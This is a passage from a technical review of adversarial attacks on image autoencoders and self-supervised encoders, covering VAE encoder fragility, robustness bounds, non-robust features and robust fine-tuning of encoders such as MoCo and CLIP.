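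where $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The decoder $g$ turns $z$ into a reconstruction $g(z)$. Most robustness tests skip the random draw and use $\mu(x)$ as the representation.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability $p(x)$ that the model gives to each training image when $z$ comes from a fixed standard Gaussian $p(z)$. That probability is too expensive to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO):

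$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term is larger when reconstructions are better. If the decoder has Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $v$, this term is the average of $-\|x-g(z)\|^2/2v$ over random draws of $z$ from $q(z|x)$, plus a constant.

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the difference between the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$. For Gaussians it equals $\tfrac12\sum_k(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-\log\sigma_k^2-1)$, so it pulls every mean towards 0 and every standard deviation towards 1. The two terms conflict because noise in $z$ makes the reconstruction worse.

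### Three attacks

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagined two people who use a VAE to compress the pictures they send each other. The sender encodes a picture of a kitten, but an attacker has altered it, and the receiver's decoder produces a request for money. Each of their attacks minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss. The attacks differ in the loss:

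- The *classifier attack* trains a classifier on the outputs of the frozen encoder and pushes the image towards a chosen class.
- The *loss attack* uses the VAE's own training loss, but compares the reconstruction with that of a target image.
- The *latent attack* reduces the distance between the encoder's outputs for the altered image and for the target, as Sabour and colleagues did with a layer of a classifier.

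Most of the results are for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a second network that learns to tell the VAE's outputs from real images. Kos and colleagues used $\mu(x)$ as the representation and found that sampling randomly instead usually made little visible difference. The figures in brackets are the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Faces (CelebA) |
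|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Fools the classifier, but many reconstructions miss the target (0.120) | No effective setting found (0.032) | Not tried |
| Loss | Most reconstructions match the target (0.131) | About 5 in 100 are convincing (0.043) | Best results (0.081) |
| Latent | Most reconstructions match the target (0.105) | About 85 in 100 are convincing (0.051) | Most reflect the target well (0.088) |

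In the digit experiments, fooling the classifier did not always replace the image's representation with one of the target digit. The attached classifier was 98% accurate on ordinary digits and almost always gave the attacker's label on altered ones. But when Kos and colleagues decoded the altered digits and classified the reconstructions, none of the digits aimed at 4 came out as a 4. Most looked like a 5. The latent attack turned between 76% and 98% of each of the other digits into a 4, but its success depended on the target image. When the target was the 8 they had picked at random, the attack never produced an 8.

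A successful latent attack suggests that the encoder is at fault. The encoder maps a picture of one digit to a vector close to that of a target image showing another digit, and the decoder correctly returns something like the target. Random noise of similar size did not noticeably change the reconstructions of digits. However, the adversarial changes were sometimes visible. In a sample of twelve altered house numbers, eleven decoded as 0, but two of the twelve already looked like a 0 to the eye and two more could be read either way.

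### What the objective does not fix

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, traced the fault to the ELBO. Averaged over the training set, it can be written as

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(x)\,q(z|x)\,\big\|\,p(x|z)\,p(z)\big) + \text{const},$$

where $\hat\pi$ gives equal weight to each training image and zero weight to every other possible image. The encoder enters only through the product $\hat\pi(x)\,q(z|x)$. For any image outside the training set this product is zero, so the encoder's output there has no effect on the objective.

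They illustrated this with a VAE small enough to display as a table. The encoder has one row for each possible observation, with its own mean and spread. The objective weights each row by how often its observation occurs in the data, so a row whose observation never occurs gets no gradient and keeps its random initial values. Two neighbouring observations can then have unrelated representations because one was in the data and the other was not.

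The decoder in the same experiment was smooth. During training, the noise in $z$ gives the decoder a cloud of vectors around each $\mu(x)$, all of which it must decode to the same image. The divergence term keeps these clouds wide, so together they cover most of the latent space. The encoder isn't trained this way, because it sees each training image without noise. A VAE can therefore generate good images and still have a fragile encoder.

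The table exaggerates the problem because in a real network all inputs share the same weights. Training on one image changes the output for others, which is why encoders work on new images at all. The argument proves only that the objective permits a steep encoder. The best evidence on whether training produces one comes from experiments that add the missing constraint.

### Adding the missing constraint

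The remedy that Cemgil and colleagues propose is a form of adversarial training without labels. For each training image $x_a$, PGD searches within the budget for the image $x_b$ whose encoding differs most. The encoder then pays a penalty for the difference. They measure it with a version of the Wasserstein distance, which for two Gaussians of this kind is, in its basic squared form,

$$\|\mu(x_a)-\mu(x_b)\|^2 + \|\sigma(x_a)-\sigma(x_b)\|^2.$$

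The penalty does not involve the decoder, so the decoder's own objective stays the same.

They tested the frozen encoders with linear probes for 17 attributes of the CelebA faces. An attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 reduced accuracy with the ordinary VAE to 0.0% on all 17. With the smooth encoder, accuracy under attack ranged from 86.5% for baldness to 0.6% for lipstick, and accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

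The highest figures probably overstate the method's robustness. Few of the faces are bald or have a moustache, so a probe can be right nearly every time by predicting that the attribute is absent, and an attack has difficulty changing that prediction. On smiling, gender and lipstick, which divide the faces more evenly, robust accuracy was about 1% or less. But the constraint clearly had an effect, because the ordinary VAE was not robust even on the rare attributes.

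As a control, Cemgil and colleagues chose $x_b$ at random instead of by attack, and robustness improved only a little. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same when they trained a classifier on noisy digits. Most random changes miss the few directions in which the encoder is steep, so training on them leaves the encoder unconstrained in those directions. If the encoder only lacked training points near each image, random neighbours should have helped more.

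*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, a follow-up by Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), constrains the encoder without using any attacks. The decoder generates an image from a vector, the encoder encodes that image, and training penalises the distance between the new vector and the original. An ordinary VAE often lacks this consistency. The table gives accuracy on coloured handwritten digits and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set (lower is better).

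| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 13.0 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 11.7 |
| Consistent with decoder samples | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 15.5 |
| Ordinary VAE, then encoder retrained on decoder samples | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 12.4 |

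The encoder trained at 0.1 resists attacks of that size but collapses at 0.2, as expected if it is still unconstrained just beyond the region that training covered. In the last row, the decoder stays fixed and the encoder trains on no new data, only on images that the decoder generated. Accuracy under attack still rises from 5.8% to 72.8%. The ordinary decoder therefore already contained much of the information needed for a robust encoder, but the original training had not transferred it to the encoder.

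On CelebA, the consistent encoder had a robust accuracy of 68.9% for eyeglasses, but only 3.6% for smiling and 7.3% for lipstick. Its reconstructions were also somewhat worse than those of an ordinary VAE, and Cemgil and colleagues suspect that the tighter constraint on the encoder is the reason.

### A guaranteed margin

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, asked how large a change a VAE is guaranteed to withstand. A reconstruction changes gradually, with no label to flip, and it also varies with the random draw. They therefore choose a radius $r$ and call the model robust to a change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to lie within $r$ of $g(\mu(x))$, the reconstruction from the original mean. The margin $R^r(x)$ is the Euclidean length below which every change passes this test. Their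 theorem gives a lower bound:

$$R^r(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\min_i \sigma_i(x)\big)\;\Phi^{-1}\big(p(\|\Delta(x)\|\le r)\big)}{\|J^\mu(x)\|_F} + \mathcal{O}(\varepsilon).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\min_i \sigma_i(x)$ is the encoder's smallest standard deviation, that is, the noise in its least noisy coordinate.
- $\Delta(x) = g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\circ\eta) - g(\mu(x))$ is the change in the reconstruction caused by the encoder's noise alone, so $p(\|\Delta(x)\|\le r)$ is the share of draws that give a good reconstruction of the unaltered image.
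- $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a share of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.
- $\|J^\mu(x)\|_F$ is the size of the encoder Jacobian, here for the mean $\mu$.
- $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon)$ stands for the error of the linear approximation.

If the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, 84% of draws decode well and the Jacobian has norm 0.5, the bound is about 0.2. The proof assumes the worst decoder, for which a flat boundary separates good reconstructions from bad ones. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the mean by at most about $\|J^\mu\|_F\|\delta\|$. The share of draws on the good side of the boundary falls to one half once the mean moves by the amount in the numerator.

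The bound has the Jacobian in the denominator, so a steep encoder has a small guaranteed margin. Camuto and colleagues could not easily test the Jacobian's effect on its own, because penalising it during training made the VAE a worse generator. Instead, they varied the noise by training VAEs on handwritten digits with a constant $\tau$ of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every standard deviation. The measured margin for $r=4$ grew with $\tau$, as did the probability that the decoder gave to the original digit after an attack.

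The benefit of $\tau$ probably comes from training with the noise, which forces the decoder to give similar outputs for a wider range of vectors, rather than from the noise itself. Suppose the decoder is roughly linear near $\mu(x)$, with largest singular value $s$. The numerator can then never exceed $r/s$, and it approaches $r/s$ as equal noise in all coordinates shrinks to zero, because almost every draw then decodes well and $\Phi^{-1}$ grows. Adding noise to a finished model of this kind would therefore not raise the bound above that limit.

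A second experiment varied the weight $\beta$ of the divergence term in the ELBO. As $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 10, the encoder's noise increased, its Jacobian shrank and the margin grew. Because the noise and the Jacobian changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Camuto and colleagues explain the smaller Jacobian with an approximate objective that penalises $\|J^\mu(x)\,x\|^2$. This term penalises only the response in the direction of the image itself, so it does not fully explain why the whole Jacobian shrank.

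The guarantee also covers only small changes to the input. For ReLU networks, it is exact only while the changed input stays within the same linear piece. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that larger encoders depart from their linear approximation at changes of less than one grey level. But on the small networks that Camuto and colleagues tested, the bound was fairly close to the measured margin.

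### Other encoders and more data

The argument about unconstrained encoders does not depend on random sampling. A deterministic autoencoder minimises the average of $\|x_i - g(f(x_i))\|^2$ over the training images $x_i$. This objective, too, places no constraint on the encoder's output at other inputs. The bound also still holds, and with no noise and a locally linear decoder it becomes $r/(s\,\|J^\mu(x)\|_F)$, the permitted change in the output divided by the product of the decoder's and encoder's steepness.

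Researchers disagree about whether the variational design is part of the problem. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues note that others have blamed it for the vulnerability of VAEs, and propose a robust deterministic autoencoder as an alternative. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, found deterministic autoencoders slightly more robust than VAEs, though the difference almost vanished on images of faces. But they perturbed the vector $z$ directly, so their experiment tested the decoder, not the encoder. Camuto and colleagues cite earlier work that found VAEs more robust than deterministic autoencoders to changes in the image. The small autoencoder that Szegedy and colleagues fooled in 2013 was deterministic, so removing the random sampling does not by itself remove the vulnerability.

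The argument also applies to self-supervised encoders, with one exception. Methods that compare two views of a picture also constrain the encoder on altered versions of that picture, but only for the kinds of alteration used to produce the views, such as blurring. This would fit the results of Pulfer and colleagues, who found that DINOv2 tolerated strong blurring but not their attack.

More data would help only in part. Additional photographs would fill gaps between the existing ones, but they would not cover images with adversarial noise, which are not natural images. If real images hardly vary in some direction, even a larger collection contains almost no examples that would constrain the encoder along it. In the formula, replacing $\hat\pi$ with the true distribution of images still leaves zero weight wherever real images never occur. Sensor noise in real photographs may keep the weight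 from being exactly zero, but the control with random neighbours suggests that such noise would constrain the encoder only weakly.

### The encoders inside image generators

The most widely used VAEs today are probably those in latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses an image, the diffusion model works on the compressed version, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels. These encoders were trained on far larger and more varied collections than the digits and faces above, but they are still vulnerable. Tools such as PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze use this vulnerability to protect pictures from unwanted editing or imitation. They add faint perturbations to a picture so that a generator produces poor results from it.

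Work on these tools suggests that the encoder is the weak part. *CAT* (2025) found distorted representations for every protection method it examined. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports small experiments in which attacks became much weaker when they could not use the encoder's gradients. Neither finding explains why the encoder is weak, since an encoder could be steep for reasons other than a lack of constraint between training points.

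Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, came closer to testing the explanation by retraining only the encoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE on 100,000 unlabeled images. They used PGD to perturb each image by up to 8 levels out of 255, and trained the encoder to produce a vector from which the frozen decoder could rebuild the original. A second penalty kept the encoder's mean and variance on unaltered images close to their values before retraining.

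They then edited 100 images with and without protective perturbations and measured the FID between the two sets of results. Retraining the encoder reduced the FID from 221 to 68 for PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist and from 86 to 57 for Glaze. Reconstructions of ordinary images improved on three of four measures and became slightly worse on the fourth. Good compression therefore doesn't require the original encoder's fragility. The retrained encoder was about as good on ordinary images and much less sensitive to these perturbations, but nothing in the original training favored such an encoder. A harder test would be to compute new perturbations against the retrained encoder.

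Attacks can also exploit the encoder's variance. Camuto and colleagues found that most of the damage to small VAEs came from changes in the mean, and their theorem assumes that the perturbation does not change the variance. *VOID* (2026) describes a protective perturbation that greatly increases the variance in a latent diffusion model. Edited pictures remained severely blurred even after the strongest simulated opponent retrained the encoder, the decoder and the diffusion network on the protected image. Adding a penalty that pulled the encoder's distribution back towards the standard Gaussian sped up the retraining but did not restore usable editing. For these larger models, a bound that treats the variance as fixed may miss an important kind of attack.

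### What is different about classifiers

There is a similar explanation for classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* mentions the idea that adversarial changes push an image away from the set of natural images, and a classifier's loss is also an average over training examples. But a classifier is trained on labels as well, so it can learn to rely on a faint pattern that happens to predict the class, and it may be sensitive to that pattern because the pattern was useful. An autoencoder has no labels from which to learn such a pattern. Cemgil and colleagues explain its sensitivity without one, by the fact that training leaves the encoder unconstrained between training points.

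The two accounts lead to different expectations about transfer. In the table model, the encoder's behaviour away from the data depends entirely on its random starting values. If the same were true of large networks, two encoders trained from different starting values would be steep in unrelated directions, and an attack on one would rarely work on the other. That would fit the rare transfer Pulfer and colleagues saw between self-supervised encoders. But the transfer Szegedy and colleagues saw between classifiers is hard to explain unless both networks had learned some of the same fragile patterns.

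## Fragile but useful patterns in the data

Two classifiers might learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns are present in the images and help predict the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) builds a theory on this idea. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network comes to rely on any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. An attacker can then fool the network by overwriting only the faint patterns.

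Tanay and Griffin showed that a linear classifier has adversarial examples only if its weights respond to something people do not see or do not use. The linear explanation leaves open why training would produce such weights. If faint patterns predict the class, weights that respond to them help the classifier predict it.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions apply to two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

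$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$, so its average correlation with the label becomes negative under attack.

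Suppose that small colour images with 3,072 pixel values contain a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses. In one class, the pattern raises or lowers each value by 0.005, about one grey level, and in the other class the pattern is inverted. Each value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single value identifies the class correctly only 52% of the time. But averaging all 3,072 values, each multiplied by its sign in the pattern, reduces the noise to 0.0018 and identifies the class correctly 99.7% of the time. This average, once scaled, is a feature with $\rho \approx 0.94$. An attacker can invert the pattern by changing each value by 0.01, which changes the correlation to $-0.94$. To a person, both the pattern and the attack look like noise, if they are visible at all.

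Ordinary training lets a classifier rely on a predictive feature that an attacker can easily change, because the loss depends on how well the feature predicts the label, not on how easily it can be changed. Adversarial training penalises this reliance because it lowers accuracy on attacked images.

### Training on images with the fragile patterns removed

Ilyas and colleagues could not remove non-robust features from photographs directly, so they used a robust classifier to decide what to keep. They built a new training set from CIFAR-10 as follows:

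1. Train a classifier adversarially, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Let $g$ be the map from an image to the classifier's next-to-last layer.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image at random, regardless of its label.
3. Starting from that random image, adjust the pixels by gradient descent to minimise $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$, with no limit on the total change.
4. Store the result $x_r$ with the label $y$.

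The new image contains the patterns that the robust classifier uses in $x$. Its other patterns come from the random starting image, so they should be unrelated to $y$. Ilyas and colleagues then trained, without any attacks, a new network on these images and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier in step 1.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
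|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with a robust classifier | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary classifier | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set gave a network that was still right about half the time under the smaller attack. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered this by no more than two percentage points, so the result does not depend on a weak attack. The network is much less robust than one trained adversarially, and building the images required adversarial training. But the new network itself was trained without attacks, so its robustness must have come from the data.

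The third step is the attack of Sabour and colleagues with no limit on how much the image can change. In the control, the rebuilt images tended to look like the random images they started from, just as Sabour's altered images looked like their sources. Even so, a network trained on the rebuilt images classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

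A second experiment asked whether fragile patterns alone are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class $t$, either at random or by a fixed rule (the next class in the list).
3. Use PGD to change the image, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so that the classifier assigns it to $t$. This budget works out to about 2.3 levels out of 255 for a typical pixel value.
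4. Store the altered image with the label $t$.

To a person, the resulting dataset looks like a set of almost unchanged pictures with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on this dataset and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

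| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on next-class labels scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. A network that relied on what people see would have done worse than guessing, because it would have learned to give nearly every picture the label of the following class. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. With random targets, some of the accuracy may instead come from the perturbation shifting the robust features slightly towards the target. Gabriel Goh found that this leak accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The objection applies less to the next-class version, because there the robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

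The theory also explains why attacks transfer between classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with next-class labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks computed for the original network, as one would expect if they pick up the same fragile patterns. But the theory does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

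### What "useful" means without labels

Both definitions use the label $y$, and both experiments start from a classifier trained on labels. A self-supervised encoder has no $y$ during training, so the theory applies to it only if "useful" is defined differently. There are two natural ways to redefine it.

A feature could be useful for the self-supervised task. In contrastive learning, a feature helps if it takes similar values on two views $v$ and $v^+$ of one image and different values on other images. With the same scaling as before, the definitions carry over if the feature's value on the other view takes the place of the label:

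$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(v)\,f(v^+)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, f(v+\delta)\,f(v^+)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A feature that meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$ helps the encoder match views but is easy to attack. This version does not use classes, so it can also explain why attacks ruin image search.

Alternatively, a feature could be useful for a later linear probe. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines usefulness by probe accuracy and finds that non-robust features taken from supervised classifiers help self-supervised training very little. The probe uses labels only after the encoder has finished learning, so this definition describes which fragile patterns matter to a user but does not explain why the encoder learned them.

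A feature can be useful for the self-supervised training task without being useful for classification. For example, a speck of dust on the lens could help an encoder match two views of a photograph, but it wouldn't help a classifier tell whether the photograph shows a cat. An attack on such a feature would move the representation but have little effect on a good probe's predictions.

Under the first meaning, faint patterns should matter little to models that reconstruct pixels. In the example above, leaving out the pattern would add only $0.005^2 = 0.000025$ per pixel value to the squared reconstruction error, compared with 0.01 from the noise. An autoencoder therefore gains almost nothing by encoding the pattern, even if the pattern identifies the class almost perfectly. Yet autoencoders are vulnerable too, and the lack of constraint between training points explains this more easily than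 useful fragile patterns do.

### A faint pattern that tells images apart

Faint patterns matter much more in contrastive learning, because the task is to recognise two views of the same image among many others. If every photograph carried ten independent patterns like the one above, each either plain or inverted, they would form a code with 1,024 possible values. That would be enough to tell most of the images in a training batch apart without any information about what they show. Real photographs carry weaker versions of such codes in camera sensor noise or the traces of file compression.

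Whether an encoder can use a pattern depends on the alterations that produce the two views of each picture. Random cropping and resizing would disrupt a pattern tied to fixed positions, because the two views show different parts of the picture at different scales. They would have less effect on a property of the whole picture, such as its noise level. Colour shifts would hide a faint colour cast but leave the texture, and blurring would remove fine texture but leave broad, faint variations in brightness. Only patterns that survive all the alterations used in training remain useful, and training doesn't test whether they also survive an attack.

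Some encoders store traces of how an image was processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained linear classifiers to predict this processing from the outputs of 47 frozen encoders. Encoders trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, stored the most traces. With some of them, the classifiers predicted JPEG compression (six levels), sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy. The self-supervised encoders, versions of DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3, generally stored the least.

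The encoders also retain information about the type of camera used. Ramos and colleagues took the ten photographs with representations closest to a given photograph's and counted how many came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or not. The share was 70.0% for a CLIP encoder, 58.3% for MoCo v3 and 54.1% for DINOv2. They suggest that CLIP retains more because its training does not use strong image alterations, which fits the argument above. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of those alterations, since the encoders also differ in data and objective, and many supervised encoders also retained traces of image processing well.

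Removing these traces does not make an encoder robust. DINOv2 and MoCo v3 store relatively little information about how images were processed, yet label-free attacks succeed against both. If fragile but useful patterns cause this vulnerability, the usual alterations must leave them intact.

### Shortcuts in contrastive learning

A contrastive encoder can also solve its task with patterns that are easy to detect but not very informative. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that the contrastive loss alone does not prevent this. In an idealised setting with many independent features and unlimited other images for comparison, an encoder that ignores a given feature can reach the same minimum loss as one that represents it.

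They also observed the problem in practice when they trained 33 encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss represented colour better, but shape and texture worse. Changing the temperature $\tau$, or choosing more similar images for the encoder to separate, improved how well the encoders represented shape and texture but made them represent colour worse.

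Their remedy, *implicit feature modification*, resembles adversarial training but changes the representations instead of the images. Let $v$ be the representation of one view, $v^+$ that of the other view of the same image, and $v_i^-$ those of other images, with $v$ scaled to length 1. The change that raises the contrastive loss most, within a Euclidean limit $\varepsilon$ on each representation, has a simple form:

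$$v^+ \leftarrow v^+ - \varepsilon v, \qquad v_i^- \leftarrow v_i^- + \varepsilon v.$$

It makes the matching view look less similar to $v$ and every other image more similar. Because $v \cdot v = 1$, each similarity changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, and the modified loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{(v\cdot v^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(v\cdot v^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(v\cdot v_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

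The method requires no search, so it adds almost no computation. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.2$, it divides the matching view's weight relative to each other view by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} = e \approx 2.7$. An encoder that separated the images by one easy feature now has to find other differences too. Training minimises the average of the ordinary and modified losses. On the artificial images, accuracy improved for colour, shape and texture at once.

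Robinson and colleagues then tested which kinds of features had improved, using a version of the mislabelling experiment. They froze a contrastive encoder, trained a linear probe on it, and altered each training image until the probe assigned it a random class. They then trained new probes on the altered images, using the true labels to measure robust features and the random labels to measure non-robust ones. Averaged over four image collections, implicit feature modification raised the robust score and left the non-robust score nearly unchanged, at 55.5% compared with 56.7% for ordinary SimCLR.

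The 56.7% is limited evidence that an encoder trained without labels has learned fragile patterns that predict classes, because this test is much weaker than the original. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network from pixels, and got the same kind of result with different network designs. Robinson and colleagues kept the encoder that the attack had used and retrained only the linear layer. Every random label in the training set was by construction the first probe's prediction, so the new probe could score well by copying the first one, whether or not the perturbations contained patterns found in ordinary images.

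The result does show that an encoder can gain robust features without losing fragile ones. Robinson and colleagues also compared their method, implicit feature modification, with a form of contrastive training that attacks the images themselves. Attacking the images gave higher accuracy under attack but lower accuracy on ordinary images. Training apparently has to penalise fragile features directly to make an encoder robust.

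### Adversarial fine-tuning without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska adversarially trained a MoCo v2 encoder without labels. They continued the finished encoder's contrastive training for ten more epochs, adding an attacked copy of one view of each picture. The encoder had to match both the clean and the attacked copy with the other view. They made three versions, each with a different attack. The first attack moved the representation towards another image's, the second moved it as far as possible from its original position, and the third raised the contrastive loss.

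| Attack used in fine-tuning | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Impersonation success, 3 steps | Impersonation success, 50 steps | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy, low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 0.0% | 34.2% | 76.4% | 67.4% | 62.2% |
| Towards another image | 17.0% | 18.9% | 76.2% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Away from the original | 35.6% | 15.7% | 71.8% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
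| Raising the contrastive loss | 64.4% | 15.2% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 55.4% |

After fine-tuning, up to 64.4% of attacked pictures were still closest to their own originals, compared with none before. Fine-tuning also lowered probe accuracy on ImageNet by 7 to 10 points, with the largest drop in the most robust encoder.

Long impersonation attacks on the fine-tuned encoders succeeded almost as often as before, but the perturbations now visibly distorted the picture and sometimes resembled parts of the target animal, whereas earlier ones had looked like noise. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues would predict this, because if an encoder no longer responds to faint patterns, an attacker has to change the patterns that people see.

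The last column of the table gives some idea of what the encoders lost in fine-tuning. Petrov and Kwiatkowska removed the finest detail (the high frequencies) from the pictures and trained a separate probe on the filtered pictures. Without the fine detail, the original encoder lost about 5 points of accuracy and the fine-tuned ones lost less than 2, which left the fine-tuned encoders only 4 to 7 points behind the original. So between a third and a half of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning had come from fine detail, the first place one would look for patterns that are useful, fragile and hard to see.

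### Is this the cost that the theory predicts?

Ilyas and colleagues worked out a case in which making a classifier robust necessarily lowers its accuracy. Images from two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu)$, which puts a large weight on any direction in which the data vary little compared with the gap between the classes.

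In an example with two coordinates, the first has means of ±1 for the two classes and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is more informative, and the best classifier gives it 40 times the weight. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but an adversarial change of length 0.2 reduces its accuracy to 9%. A classifier that ignores the second coordinate still has 79% accuracy under the same attack. Without an attack, its accuracy is 84%, nearly 15 points lower than the best classifier's, because it doesn't use the fragile but informative coordinate.

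The fall in MoCo v2's probe accuracy looks like the same trade-off, but it does not prove that the encoder lost useful fragile patterns. Fine-tuning could damage an encoder for other reasons, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska do not report a control encoder trained for ten extra epochs without attacks, so it is unclear how much of the loss the attacks caused. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which ordinary training finds a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists, so their theory does not require robustness to reduce accuracy.

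The experiment with MoCo v3, a transformer, offers a partial check. Similar fine-tuning reduced its probe accuracy from 68.6% to between 65.3% and 67.9%, a much smaller loss, but it also gained much less robustness. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy stayed at zero, and long impersonation attacks succeeded more often than before. Of the two encoders, the one that gained more robustness also lost more accuracy.

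On coloured digits, however, the smooth encoder in Cemgil and colleagues' variational autoencoder was much more robust than the ordinary one and also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. This may be because autoencoders learn few useful fragile patterns, as the small effect of faint patterns on reconstruction error suggests. Another possible reason is that digits are much easier to tell apart than the thousand classes of ImageNet, so an encoder may be able to do without fine detail on them. Making both kinds of encoder robust on the same images would help to separate the two reasons.

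### The cost in robust CLIP encoders

Recent work on CLIP mostly finds the same trade. CLIP can classify a picture without a probe by comparing its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Its training uses captions instead of class labels, so it is not a purely self-supervised model, but one of the main ways to make it robust needs only images. This method, FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a new encoder $f$ to give an attacked image the representation that the original encoder $f_0$ gave to the clean one:

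$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

If $f_0(x)$ depends partly on fragile patterns, the new encoder cannot fully succeed, because the attack has overwritten patterns it needs. In that case, we should expect some loss of accuracy.

In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) measured this loss and tried to reduce it. Their method uses the same objective but also requires the new representation of clean images to stay within a set distance of the original one. The table gives the average accuracy of a CLIP encoder on 13 image collections not used in fine-tuning. Budgets are in levels out of 255.

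| Method | Training budget | No attack | Attack of 1 level | Attack of 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 1 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 1.8% |
| LORE | 1 | 60.5% | 38.7% | 3.0% |
| FARE | 2 | 54.1% | 39.4% | 9.4% |
| LORE | 2 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| FARE | 4 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
| LORE | 4 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 22.5% |

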